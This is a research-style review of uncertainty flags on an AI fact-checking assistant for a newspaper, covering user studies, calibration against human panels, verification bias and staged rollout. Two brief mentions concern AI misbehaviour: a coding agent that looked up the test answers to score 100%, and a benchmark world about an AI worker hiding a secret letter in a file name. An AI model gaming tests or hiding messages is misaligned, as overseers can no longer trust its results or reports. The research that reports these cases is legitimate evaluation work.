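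The step diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% among those shown no uncertainty display. They also clicked fewer links, but the paper's figures for links are inconsistent, so the size of that drop is uncertain. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarized the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a form of internal verification. If so, a newspaper editor who sees the diagram risks feeling that she has checked a claim when she has only read more output from the same model.

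Like the diagram, the single percentage lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but it had no reliable effect on agreement or the overall amount of checking. None of the displays reliably changed how much people said afterwards that they trusted the system.

Granularity may not have caused these differences. The percentages for answers and steps came from the model's self-reports, the shading came from token probabilities, and the three displays looked very different. The researchers also left the numbers uncalibrated to match what current products could show.

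Doubt improved accuracy in one experiment and not in the other, perhaps because the later participants were already more skeptical. Without any uncertainty display, they agreed with 67% of the AI's answers, while the comparable group in the data Kim and colleagues collected in 2023 agreed with 81%. Checking also didn't always help. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got half the questions wrong. An editor checking the council's minutes has an easier task than a layperson reading about a rare disease, so checking might help her more.

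### Highlighting, hiding and color-coding

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared marking doubtful content with hiding it. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists and read four AI-written biographies of people they didn't know. After each one, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were wrong. The researchers used human labels to decide which claims to mark or hide, so the displays had none of the errors an automatic detector would make.

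| Display | Trust (1–5) | Accuracy of judgments | Opened the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the wrong facts raised trust above that in the other three groups. It also led to better judgments than highlighting the wrong facts, though not reliably better than showing no marks. People who read the vague version agreed with fewer false statements than people who saw those statements highlighted. The differences in checking could be due to chance. Still, people shown accurate highlights were the least accurate, perhaps because some relied on the highlights instead of opening the reference.

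Do and Geyer see hiding as a promising way to build trust, but their set-up favors it. They deleted only false statements, which makes a text better, so people were right to trust it more. A real detector would also delete true statements, and readers who don't know the subject would have trouble noticing. Hiding also doesn't suit the newspaper well, because the assistant there comments on claims that a writer has already made. If it hides its doubt about a claim, the claim goes to print unchecked.

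Color-coding attracted more attention in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The 26 participants, who included journalists, filmmakers and game writers, spent 20 minutes developing climate stories with each of two versions of an AI assistant. Both quoted source documents and had numbered citation badges. One also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red to show how closely it matched the source, and clicking the underline opened the exact passage.

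Trust rose from 4.58 with the plain version to 5.11 with the color-coded version, on a seven-point scale. The number of times each person hovered over a citation rose from 3.5 to 21.4, but 525 of the 555 hovers in the color-coded version were on underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers on the badges fell from about 3.5 per person to 1.2. Opening a source document is a better sign of checking, and that rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 times per person, which could be chance. Looks of under 30 seconds did increase reliably. The study didn't measure agreement or accuracy.

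The colors directed attention to the right places. Among people who hovered over both kinds of underline, each low-confidence one received 3.2 hovers on average and each high-confidence one 0.9. Only 84 of 1,340 quotations (6%) were yellow or red, and when the researchers checked these by hand, 79 were faulty. This flag was therefore right 94% of the time, far more often than the newspaper's original flag, which is right 17% of the time. However, quotations are easier to check, because software can compare them with their sources almost word for word, which it can't do for a claim such as whether the city's buses are unreliable.

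*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to its evidence. People trusted the language model less when they saw these links, but neither their reliance on it nor their confidence changed significantly. One explanation the researchers offer is that people became more skeptical of the model but found the interface itself trustworthy.

### Saying why a claim is unclear

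A percentage, a color or a hedge shows that the assistant is unsure, but not why. The newspaper's flags could instead read "the traffic office and the university disagree", "the claim doesn't define 'unreliable'" and "the search found no record of the council's vote".

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE that writes such explanations from conflicts and agreements in the evidence. It has three steps:

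1. A model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The entropy of its probabilities for these three labels measures its uncertainty.
2. Software uses the model's attention weights, which link words in the input to one another, to find pairs of phrases that mattered to the judgment. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. The first model writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs.

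For the bridge claim, one pair might be "shorter journeys" in the traffic office's report and "longer journeys" in the university's survey.

Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two came from different versions of CLUE, and one came from an ordinary prompt that asked the model to point out conflicting or supporting passages. Random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The raters put one first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality, so their preference for CLUE was small for helpfulness and close to zero for overall quality. Sun and colleagues describe these results as a consistent preference for CLUE. The raters often disagreed with one another.

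An explanation can help readers without giving the real reason for the model's doubt. To test this, the researchers inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations were more likely to mention words that had a larger effect on the model's uncertainty. The correlation was between −0.03 and −0.13 for the ordinary prompt and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the better version of CLUE, where 1 would be perfect. This is an improvement, but still a weak correlation. It may matter less to an editor, who can open both sources and see whether they conflict.

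CLUE covers only part of the "unclear" category. It explains conflicts in the evidence, so it could help with the bridge, but Sun and colleagues leave missing evidence and gaps in the model's knowledge to later work. They also didn't compare CLUE with percentages or hedges. Their raters judged the explanations without using them in a task, so the ranking provides no evidence on how the explanations affect readers' trust, agreement, checking or accuracy.

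Two other studies do compare explanations with simpler signs of doubt. Sun and colleagues report in *Show me the evidence* (2026) that participants in an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking found explanations of the model's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict and a number alone. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that picks out doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests responses. Eighteen people verified text with this system and with one that gave plain confidence cues. They could do only a limited amount of checking, much like the editor who must choose fifty claims a day. With U-Lens they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding. Because the system combined explanations with ranking and suggested responses, the study can't show how much the explanations contributed.

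In preliminary interviews, Mei and colleagues also found that people's doubts aren't always about a single sentence. One reader noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. An explanation could point out that contradiction, which could be lost if each sentence only had a confidence number.

The main argument against explanations comes from the step diagram that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, which also laid out supporting and opposing points. People who saw it checked less. An explanation that quotes and links to the conflicting sources might avoid this, since the evidence would come from outside the model, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation.

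### No evidence yet on habituation

Most of these results come from a single session. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on it, and those shown any uncertainty saw it on four answers. An editor who gets 50 flags a day would see 12,000 in 240 working days. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly. A 20-minute experiment can't show whether the response would weaken, as it did in the Seoul hospital where doctors began to override more alerts after a year, or strengthen, as it might if editors find that the flags are usually right.

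A brief search of research preprints found no study that followed people's responses to AI uncertainty flags over several weeks. The search didn't cover usage data from deployed products, which may contain such evidence.

Researchers have asked for longer studies. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people who use language models, calls the change in trust over time a central open question, because its data come from a single point in time. Repeating such a survey every month wouldn't be enough, because what participants say about their checking may not match what they do. Some said they verified everything a model produced, yet accepted its summaries uncritically.

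## Checking the confidence numbers before users see them

The designers can check whether the confidence numbers are right without showing editors any flags. They run the assistant on claims from the archive, obtain a correct answer for each claim, and compare the confidence numbers with those answers. This measures calibration and resolution, but not how editors will respond. Correct answers are hard to get for claims in the "unclear" category. No record can show whether "The city's buses are unreliable" was true, so the designers have to use a reference panel's judgment as the correct answer.

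### Setting up the panel

The judges should work alone, without seeing the assistant's label or its confidence. Judges who see "unclear, 0.85" may be swayed towards that label, much as people in the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues often accepted an AI's wrong answers. That would make the assistant look more accurate than it is.

The designers must also decide what evidence to give the judges. Judges who see only what the assistant's search found should label the stadium loan "unclear", but judges who also have the council's minutes should label it "supported". The first arrangement tests how well the assistant reads its evidence, and the second tests the whole product. A panel can do both by labeling each claim from the assistant's evidence, then searching for ten minutes and labeling it again. The designers can also use the results of that search to check a separate confidence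 number, the probability that more evidence would settle the claim.

### Vote shares instead of majority votes

If 60 of 100 careful editors would label the bridge claim "unclear", 30 "supported" and 10 "contradicted", a majority vote records "unclear" and discards the other 40 opinions. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration against majority votes is the wrong test when people have good reasons to disagree.

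They imagine an oracle, a classifier that knows the vote shares for every item and reports them as its probabilities. For the bridge claim, it gives "unclear" a probability of 0.6. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence is lower, and ECE measures that difference as error.

Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators chose sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new labels for each pair. On one part of the dataset, the oracle, which reproduces human opinion exactly, had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored better, with an ECE of 0.14, although it matched the majority label on only 74% of the pairs.

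This is a strong argument against calling the oracle miscalibrated, but it doesn't rule out majority votes altogether. The oracle's 0.6 is the probability that one randomly chosen editor would say "unclear". The probability that most of the 100 editors would say so is 1. ECE goes wrong here because it compares a number about one proposition with outcomes for another. If the newspaper wants the probability that its panel would choose "unclear", the panel's majority label is the right outcome, but the size of the panel becomes part of the proposition. With three judges drawn at random, the probability that at least two say "unclear" is

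0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65.

With eleven judges, the probability that at least six say so is about 0.75. If designers calibrate on a panel of three and later expand it to eleven, their confidence numbers will no longer be calibrated, even though the claims and the editors' opinions have not changed.

To predict how opinion divides, the designers should compare the assistant's probabilities with the vote shares directly. Baan and colleagues use the total variation distance for this, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the assistant gives the three labels 0.95, 0.05 and 0 on the bridge claim, the distance is

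(|0.95 − 0.6| + |0.05 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.1|) / 2 = 0.35.

Unlike ECE, this measure gives a result for a single claim and needs no bins. It can also show when recalibration lowers ECE without bringing the model much closer to human opinion. Baan and colleagues recalibrated RoBERTa with temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched human opinion almost exactly on fewer pairs.

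A distance of zero is unrealistic because vote shares are estimates. To set a fairer target, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and measured how far the vote shares of these small panels were from those of the full panel. The errors of two such panels had almost the same distribution, while RoBERTa's errors reached much higher values, with or without temperature scaling. The newspaper could set its own target this way by collecting many votes on a few dozen claims.

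Small panels exaggerate agreement. If editors are evenly split on a claim, two judges will give the same label half the time. Dai and colleagues studied this in simulations with known true probabilities and 1 to 50 ratings per item. With few ratings, a system could predict quite accurately how the ratings would divide and still be far from the true distribution of probabilities. More ratings narrowed the gap.

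### Using a model as the judge

A panel is expensive, so designers may want another language model to label the claims. They would first check this model's labels against human labels on a smaller set. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this check can lead designers to choose the wrong judge when more than one label is defensible.

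Suppose editors think both "unclear" and "supported" are defensible for each of 100 claims like the one about the bridge, but choose "unclear" if they have to pick one. Model A also marks both labels as defensible, but its single-label output is "supported". Model B marks only "unclear" as defensible.

| Agreement with the editors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| When everyone must choose one label | 0% | 100% |
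| When everyone lists all defensible labels | 100% | 0% |

If the newspaper wants to know which claims an editor could defend as "supported", model A is right every time and model B never is, but the usual check would select model B.

Real models differ in this way. Guerdan and colleagues asked commercial models to rate the same items both ways and measured how often a model that had chosen the negative rating would also accept the positive one. When the models rated whether summaries were fluent, this share ranged from 10% to 53%. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected with the usual check performed up to 31% worse on practical tasks, such as deciding which outputs to filter out, than judges selected with lists of defensible ratings.

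The existing datasets recorded only one choice per person, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating. They repeated the analysis for a range of assumed rates, and the 31% loss is the worst case they found.

They prefer to add an option, such as "maybe", and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. "Unclear" could be that option for the newspaper, but only if the instructions reserve it for claims with more than one defensible label and put claims with missing records in another category. Otherwise the judges should tick every label they could defend. If the newspaper already has a large set of single-choice labels, it can have people rate a small sample both ways and use the results to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete lists.

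A model judge that reads the same search results as the assistant will also label the stadium loan "unclear", and the shared mistake will count as a correct label, even if the judge has better instructions.

### How many claims a check needs

Suppose the panel agrees with about half the labels in one confidence bin. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points in 95% of samples, the designers need

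n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384 claims.

Five bins of equal size require 1,920 "unclear" claims. If a quarter of all claims are unclear, the assistant has to process about 7,700 claims to find that many. At ten minutes per claim for each person, a panel of three would spend 960 hours in total on the labels.

With the example's 250 unclear claims, each bin has only 50, which gives a margin of about 14 points. For a bin with a confidence of 0.6, an observed share anywhere from 46% to 74% would not give the designers good reason to change the number.

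In practice, bins rarely hold equal numbers of claims. If only 5% of unclear claims have a confidence below 0.5, as the bunching of self-reported numbers suggests, getting 384 claims in that bin takes 7,680 unclear claims, or about 31,000 claims in all. The assistant has to process all of them, but the panel only has to label 384 drawn at random from each bin.

Asking more editors about each claim can reduce the number of claims needed, depending on why the share is near one half. If editors are evenly split on every claim in the bin, five independent opinions on each of 77 claims are about as informative as one opinion on each of 384. If editors all agree on every claim and find half of the claims unclear, extra opinions only repeat the first, so the panel still needs 384 claims. Designers who don't know which case they have should spend most of their budget on more claims.

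Even a perfectly calibrated layer shows some ECE by chance, and this noise floor is higher in smaller samples. With 50 claims in each of five bins and true shares near one half, the expected ECE of such a layer is about 0.06. With 384 per bin, it falls to about 0.02. A measured ECE of 0.07 on the newspaper's 250 claims is therefore hardly evidence of miscalibration. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that output probabilities instead of text, reports each model's calibration error relative to the noise floor for a sample of the same size. To estimate its own noise floor, the newspaper can treat every confidence as correct, draw a random outcome for each claim with that probability, calculate the ECE and repeat this a thousand times.

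Testing whether the confidence numbers separate claims at all should come before recalibration and takes much less work. If the panel labels 50 high-confidence claims and 50 low-confidence ones, a difference of more than about 20 percentage points in its agreement rate between the two groups is unlikely to be chance.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Editors' daily checks of claims provide labels without extra work, but those labels are a skewed sample because editors mostly check what the assistant has flagged. Statisticians call this verification bias.

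The flag marks 230 of the assistant's 1,000 labels. Of those 230, 40 are wrong, and the flag misses 10 other wrong labels. If the editors check only the flagged labels, their records will contain 40 errors, all flagged, so the flag will appear to catch every error. If the assistant then starts making confident mistakes on a new topic, any that the flag misses will also be absent from the records.

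| | Errors among 230 flagged labels | Errors among 770 unflagged labels | Share caught, according to the records | True share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| After | 40 | 60 | 100% | 40% |

The records are the same in both rows. Collecting them for another year wouldn't help, because none of the missing errors would enter them.

To find these errors, the editors have to check a random sample of unflagged labels. If they check one in ten, that is 77 labels and about 13 hours' work, and they can estimate the total by multiplying the errors they find by ten. In the second row they should find about six errors, which is a clear warning. In the first row they should find one, but they have a 35% chance of finding none. Finding none would be compatible with as many as 28 unflagged errors, so a small sample can reveal a serious failure but can't show that the flag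 is good.

The bias also affects calibration inside "unclear". If the editors check only the fifty claims with the lowest confidence, they can't tell whether a confidence of 0.9 is right. If they check only unclear claims, they miss claims that the assistant wrongly labeled "supported" when the sources conflict. The random sample should therefore include all three labels and the full range of confidence.

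The designers should also set aside some panel labels that they never use for tuning, because scores on the labels used for tuning can mislead. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test answers while it wrote a program to predict loan defaults. The program looked up the answers and got 100% right. Removing the answer file reduced its accuracy to 83.8%. A team that repeatedly adjusts its confidence layer on the same 250 claims also fits it to known answers, though to a lesser degree and even without meaning to.

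### Simulated cases with exact probabilities

In ProbabilityBench, Dai and colleagues know the exact probability for each case because they invented the process that generates the cases. One of their simulated worlds concerns peer review. Each submission has a rating of 0, 1 or 2 on eight qualities, and a weighted sum of these ratings gives its score. The program adds a hidden random adjustment, which is zero 72% of the time, and accepts the submission if the total is at least 11.5 and there is no serious flaw in its technical validity. The model reads a short memo describing some of the qualities and must state the probability of acceptance.

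The rules make it possible to calculate the right answer. For example, the memo might leave out the novelty of a theoretical submission that is technically sound and average in everything else.

| Hidden novelty | Probability | Score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 0.48 | 10.3 | 0.05 |
| Substantial | 0.27 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| Major | 0.25 | 13.7 | 0.98 |

A score of 12.0, for example, is enough unless the adjustment is negative, which happens 14% of the time. The exact probability of acceptance given the memo is

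0.48 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.98 ≈ 0.50.

A model that states 0.8 for this submission is wrong by 0.3, whatever happens to the submission. The credit-risk world works similarly, with hidden facts about a company's finances. In another world, the model judges whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, giving each one 25 example memos with their outcomes. Eight were ordinary language models that wrote out a probability. The other eight were decision models, which are built to return probabilities directly. They scored each model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its probability from the exact one, where zero is perfect. If the true probability is 0.5 and a model outputs 0.8, the KL is about 0.22.

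Ordinary language models gave the most accurate probabilities in all three worlds. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. Decision models were usually the better value. They made up 10 of the 14 cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate, and Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in every world. A newspaper could therefore reasonably use a decision model as a third signal alongside self-reports and agreement, but the model's purpose doesn't guarantee that its numbers are right.

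Adding labeled claims to the prompt may harm a model's confidence numbers, so the newspaper should test any such change. As the number of examples rose from 0 to 50 in peer review, the average KL of Jev, a decision model, fell from 0.248 to 0.203, but that of GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. The paper's entropy figures imply that stating the overall acceptance rate of 24% for every submission would give a KL of about 0.36, so Luna with 50 examples did worse than this constant estimate.

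With the exact probabilities, researchers can also test the measures themselves. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated multicalibration error, partly because Dai and colleagues took the largest error in any combination of group and confidence bin. Peer review alone had 53 groups plus the whole population, and ten bins, so the score was the largest of up to 540 chance deviations. The estimates approached the correct values as the samples grew. A newspaper that searches many topics, writers and sources for the worst-calibrated group will likewise find one that looks poorly calibrated even if nothing is wrong, so it should compare the result with a simulated noise floor before acting.

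### How far simulated results apply to natural ambiguity

The lessons about measurement should apply to any set of claims, because sampling noise doesn't depend on where the uncertainty comes from. The ranking of the models is less likely to hold for other claims, since it already differs between worlds.

ProbabilityBench covers only some of the reasons a claim may be unclear. Its memos use fixed phrases with fixed meanings, and every case ends in a definite yes or no. The uncertainty comes from facts that the memo leaves out and from the random adjustment. This resembles the stadium loan, where a record exists but the assistant doesn't have it. The benchmark has no cases like the bus claim, where the meaning of "unreliable" is in doubt, and none where two respectable sources measured the same thing and disagree. The models also had to infer the rules of an invented world from examples, so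 a high KL may mean that a model failed to learn those rules rather than that it judges its own uncertainty badly.

More natural tests have less certain answers. ChaosNLI uses real disagreement about ordinary sentences, but 100 votes leave a margin of error of about 10 points when the votes split evenly. The Wikipedia counts that Tomov and colleagues use can be larger, with 279 passages for the *Frozen* question, but a panel might not divide its votes in the same proportions as the passages.

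The newspaper could apply the main idea of ProbabilityBench to real claims. It could take archive claims that a known record settles, remove the record from the assistant's evidence, and see what confidence the assistant gives. This would provide hundreds of cases like the stadium loan, with known answers and no need for a panel. Cases like the buses or the bridge would still need human judges.

### A "suspicious" category with a later outcome

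Radiologists have already divided an ambiguous category into degrees of risk. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for reporting breast images, has a category 4, "suspicious", for findings with a chance of cancer anywhere between 2% and 95%. Like "unclear", the label covers very different cases. The current system lets radiologists divide it into three bands:

| Band | Stated chance of cancer |
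|---|---|
| 4A, low suspicion | More than 2%, up to 10% |
| 4B, moderate suspicion | More than 10%, up to 50% |
| 4C, high suspicion | More than 50%, below 95% |

Researchers can check these bands against biopsy results. Doctors normally recommend a biopsy for every category 4 finding, and a pathologist then determines whether the tissue is cancerous. Cancer rates at biopsy have generally risen from 4A to 4C and mostly fallen within the stated ranges. Verification bias is limited within the category because doctors normally recommend biopsies even for low-risk 4A findings. It would be a much bigger problem if they took tissue only from 4C cases.

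The bands are also wide enough to check with modest samples. If 25 of 100 biopsies in band 4B find cancer, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 33%, well inside the stated range. The newspaper could use three broad bands instead of five precise values. To estimate each band's share to within 10 points, it would need 100 labeled claims per band, or 300 unclear claims out of about 1,200 claims in all.

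Radiologists can check their confidence bands against biopsies, but the newspaper can make a similar check for only some of its claims. It can check the stadium loan claim against the council's minutes, and a claim about next year's tax revenue against the accounts when they appear. It might be able to check the bridge claim if somebody runs a better survey. No later event can establish what the writer meant by "unreliable" in the bus claim, so the newspaper can only check its bands for that claim against the panel.

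## Testing the flags on users without teaching them to ignore flags

No check against an archive or a reference panel can show whether an editor who sees a flag on the stadium loan will open the council's minutes. To learn that, the designers have to show her flags, and if the flags are poor, the test may teach her to skip them. The difficulty is easier to examine as an argument:

1. Accurate confidence numbers don't show that users will act well on flags.
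2. Only showing flags to users reveals how they act.
3. If the layer is badly calibrated, its flags teach users to discount them.
4. Lost attention returns slowly and distorts later measurements.

If all four premises hold, testing a confidence layer risks causing the failure that the test is meant to detect.

### Accurate tools that don't help

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from medicine. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of AI tools for clinicians. Some of the tools improved decisions and others didn't, often for unclear reasons. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many AI early-warning systems in hospitals have had no effect on mortality.

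Some of those tools may simply have been inaccurate, but the highlights that Do and Geyer tested were all accurate and still didn't improve readers' judgments.

Developers seldom check for this. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers found that only 3 of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

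### Can a paid panel replace the newsroom?

An obvious objection to the second premise is that the designers can test the flags on people outside the newspaper. If freelance editors learn to ignore a bad flag during a paid session, the newspaper's own editors are unaffected. Villavicencio and colleagues needed only one session with recruited participants to find that a diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking, and a newspaper would much rather discover such a problem with recruits than with its own editors.

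A panel is a weaker guide to how people respond to flags in ordinary work. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied trust with a betting game and acknowledge its limits. Participants knew that researchers were watching, and they played for money rather than to find information they needed. The average session lasted 6.7 minutes. An editor on deadline has different reasons to check a claim and may see thousands of flags.

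A panel can therefore reject a bad design, but it can't show that a good one will still work after six months. The second premise holds only for long-term behavior in real work.

### What bad confidence teaches

The betting game is also the most direct evidence for the third premise. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the result. For one group, the confidence was informative throughout. For another, it was informative for ten items, then high on five wrong answers, then informative again for the last 45 items.

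The five bad items had a lasting effect. The average bet was about 5 cents in the group that saw them and 7 cents in the group that never did, and the first group judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the second. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell on both kinds of question, though more on the affected kind. A run of poor flags on vague wording could therefore lead users at the newspaper to give less attention to flags on missing records.

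For the newspaper, a confident wrong answer corresponds to a wrong label without a flag, and a right answer with low confidence corresponds to a false flag. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested right answers with low confidence. Five of them lowered bets less than five confident errors did, but reduced earnings by nearly as much. Participants later earned 4.2 cents per item after the right answers with low confidence, 4.0 after the confident errors, and 5.2 if they had seen neither. The newspaper's original flag produces 190 false flags and misses only 10 errors, so the false flags could easily do more damage overall.

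People don't always notice bad calibration, though. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who had no help in judging calibration gave an overconfident AI's confidence scores an average trust rating of 4.92, compared with 4.18 among those who had help. The players in the betting game learned the right answer after every item, but an editor learns it only if she checks, so she may take much longer to find out that the flags are poor.

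A small randomized trial limits the damage. If 10 of 100 editors see the flags, only those ten can learn to ignore them, unless they complain to colleagues. The third premise still holds, because those ten may learn to ignore the flags, but the designers can choose in advance how many editors to put at risk. However, ten editors may be too few to reveal a change in behavior.

### Does attention come back?

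The fourth premise is the least certain. In a second version of the game, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors and compared behavior up to item 40 with behavior after it.

| Confident errors | Average bet, to item 40 | Average bet, after item 40 | Correct judgments, to item 40 | Correct judgments, after item 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
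| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or nine errors, people largely recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they kept betting less. They seem to have relearned what the confidence numbers meant without regaining their willingness to act on them. The researchers call the recovery very slow, but the whole game took a few minutes, so we can't tell whether the caution would last until the next day. They suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken it.

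Studies of robots give a mixed picture:

- *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that ratings of a bathing robot's reliability fell when it began to make errors, then returned almost to their starting level while the errors continued.
- In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021), all participants reported more trust after the robot's behavior had been corrected.
- In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology after a failure made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained.

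*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites similar work by Han and Ko, who found that obvious errors sharply reduced trust and that later corrections partly repaired it. Trust can therefore recover, which counts against a strong version of the premise. But these studies mostly record what people say about a machine they are watching. The bathing robot result is also not reassuring, because trust returned without any improvement to justify it.

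People who ignore warnings also don't find out when the warnings improve. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust rose as users saw that the system was accurate, and fell after its advice left them worse off. Suppose the designers replace the original flag with the narrower one, which marks 63 of 1,000 claims and is right 40% of the time. An editor who by then checks only 5% of flags will make about three checks per 1,000 claims and find about one error, so she could work for weeks without noticing the improvement.

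Her habits would also bias the next test. If new editors would check 40% of the narrower flags but editors who remember the old ones check only 20%, a trial on the old group will make a good flag look like a failure. Each version therefore needs to be tested on some editors who haven't seen an earlier one, and the newspaper has a limited number of them.

The dilemma remains, but it is weaker. A bad layer probably makes editors less attentive to flags for a while, so the designers should find as many faults as they can before they use up any editor's patience.

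### Four stages

Medical researchers already release AI tools in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes six, in which silent validation follows two rounds of tests on existing data and precedes a study of how clinicians use the tool, a randomized trial and long-term monitoring. After its archive tests, the newspaper could use four:

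| Stage | Who sees the flags | What the designers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run, three months | Nobody | How many flags appear on live claims, and how many are right |
| Recruited panel, one session | Outside editors | Whether people understand the flags and open the evidence |
| Randomized trial, at least six months | A random group of the newspaper's editors | Whether checking changes over time, compared with editors who never see flags |
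| Wider release | Everyone except a small comparison group | Whether the results last |

Each stage exposes more people than the one before, and the designers move on only if the layer passes.

### What silent runs found in hospitals

In a silent run, the system works on live cases but users don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which blockages will need surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset. On 523 kidney images from new patients, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, because it classified every kidney as obstructed.

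The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, but many of the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs too, the score rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model and tested it on 711 further images, where it scored about 0.91.

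The clinicians never saw the faulty predictions, so they had no reason to distrust the repaired model. A claim-checker could fail the same way if, for example, the archive stores finished articles while live drafts contain editing marks.

In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) silently tested a model that warns of emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit. Over 90 days and 1,005 patients, the model warned of 73% of 99 emergencies 1 to 24 hours ahead, slightly below the 80% it had caught in older records. An existing rule-based tool caught 39%, and the staff's twice-daily assessments caught 23%.

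The run also measured how much the alerts would have interrupted staff. The model produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, almost exactly the rate expected from the older records, even though it waited 12 hours after each alert before issuing another for the same patient. Only 4% of the alerts were true by the study's definition, though some of the others came more than a day before a real emergency.

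The run couldn't measure how doctors and nurses would treat a warning that is false 24 times out of 25, or whether they could have prevented any of the 99 emergencies. A longer silent run has the same limit. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one that covered 1,052 admissions over six months. The researchers could follow the model's accuracy month by month, but clinicians saw no predictions to respond to.

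The silent run is the best time to measure calibration on live claims, because nobody is acting on the flags yet. Once staff act on a warning, they may prevent the emergency, which makes the warning look false. Similarly, an editor at the newspaper who sees a flag may rewrite the claim before anyone has judged the original label.

Silent testing also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that it complicates informed consent, because the system may withhold information that could help a patient. The ethics board for P-WIN waived consent. At the newspaper, the designers might see that the assistant has flagged a fraud accusation as doubtful just before it goes to print. They should agree beforehand that someone will alert the users in such cases and record each one.

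### Comparing editors who see flags with editors who don't

In the trial, each editor should see flags on all of her claims or none of them, because an editor who sees flags on half her claims will apply what she learns from them to the other half. If editors work closely together, the designers should assign whole desks to see flags or not.

The assistant still computes and stores flags for the group that never sees them, so the designers can compare how often each group checks the claims the assistant flagged. An election that makes everyone busier will reduce checking in both groups, so if checking falls only among editors who see flags, the flags are the likely cause.

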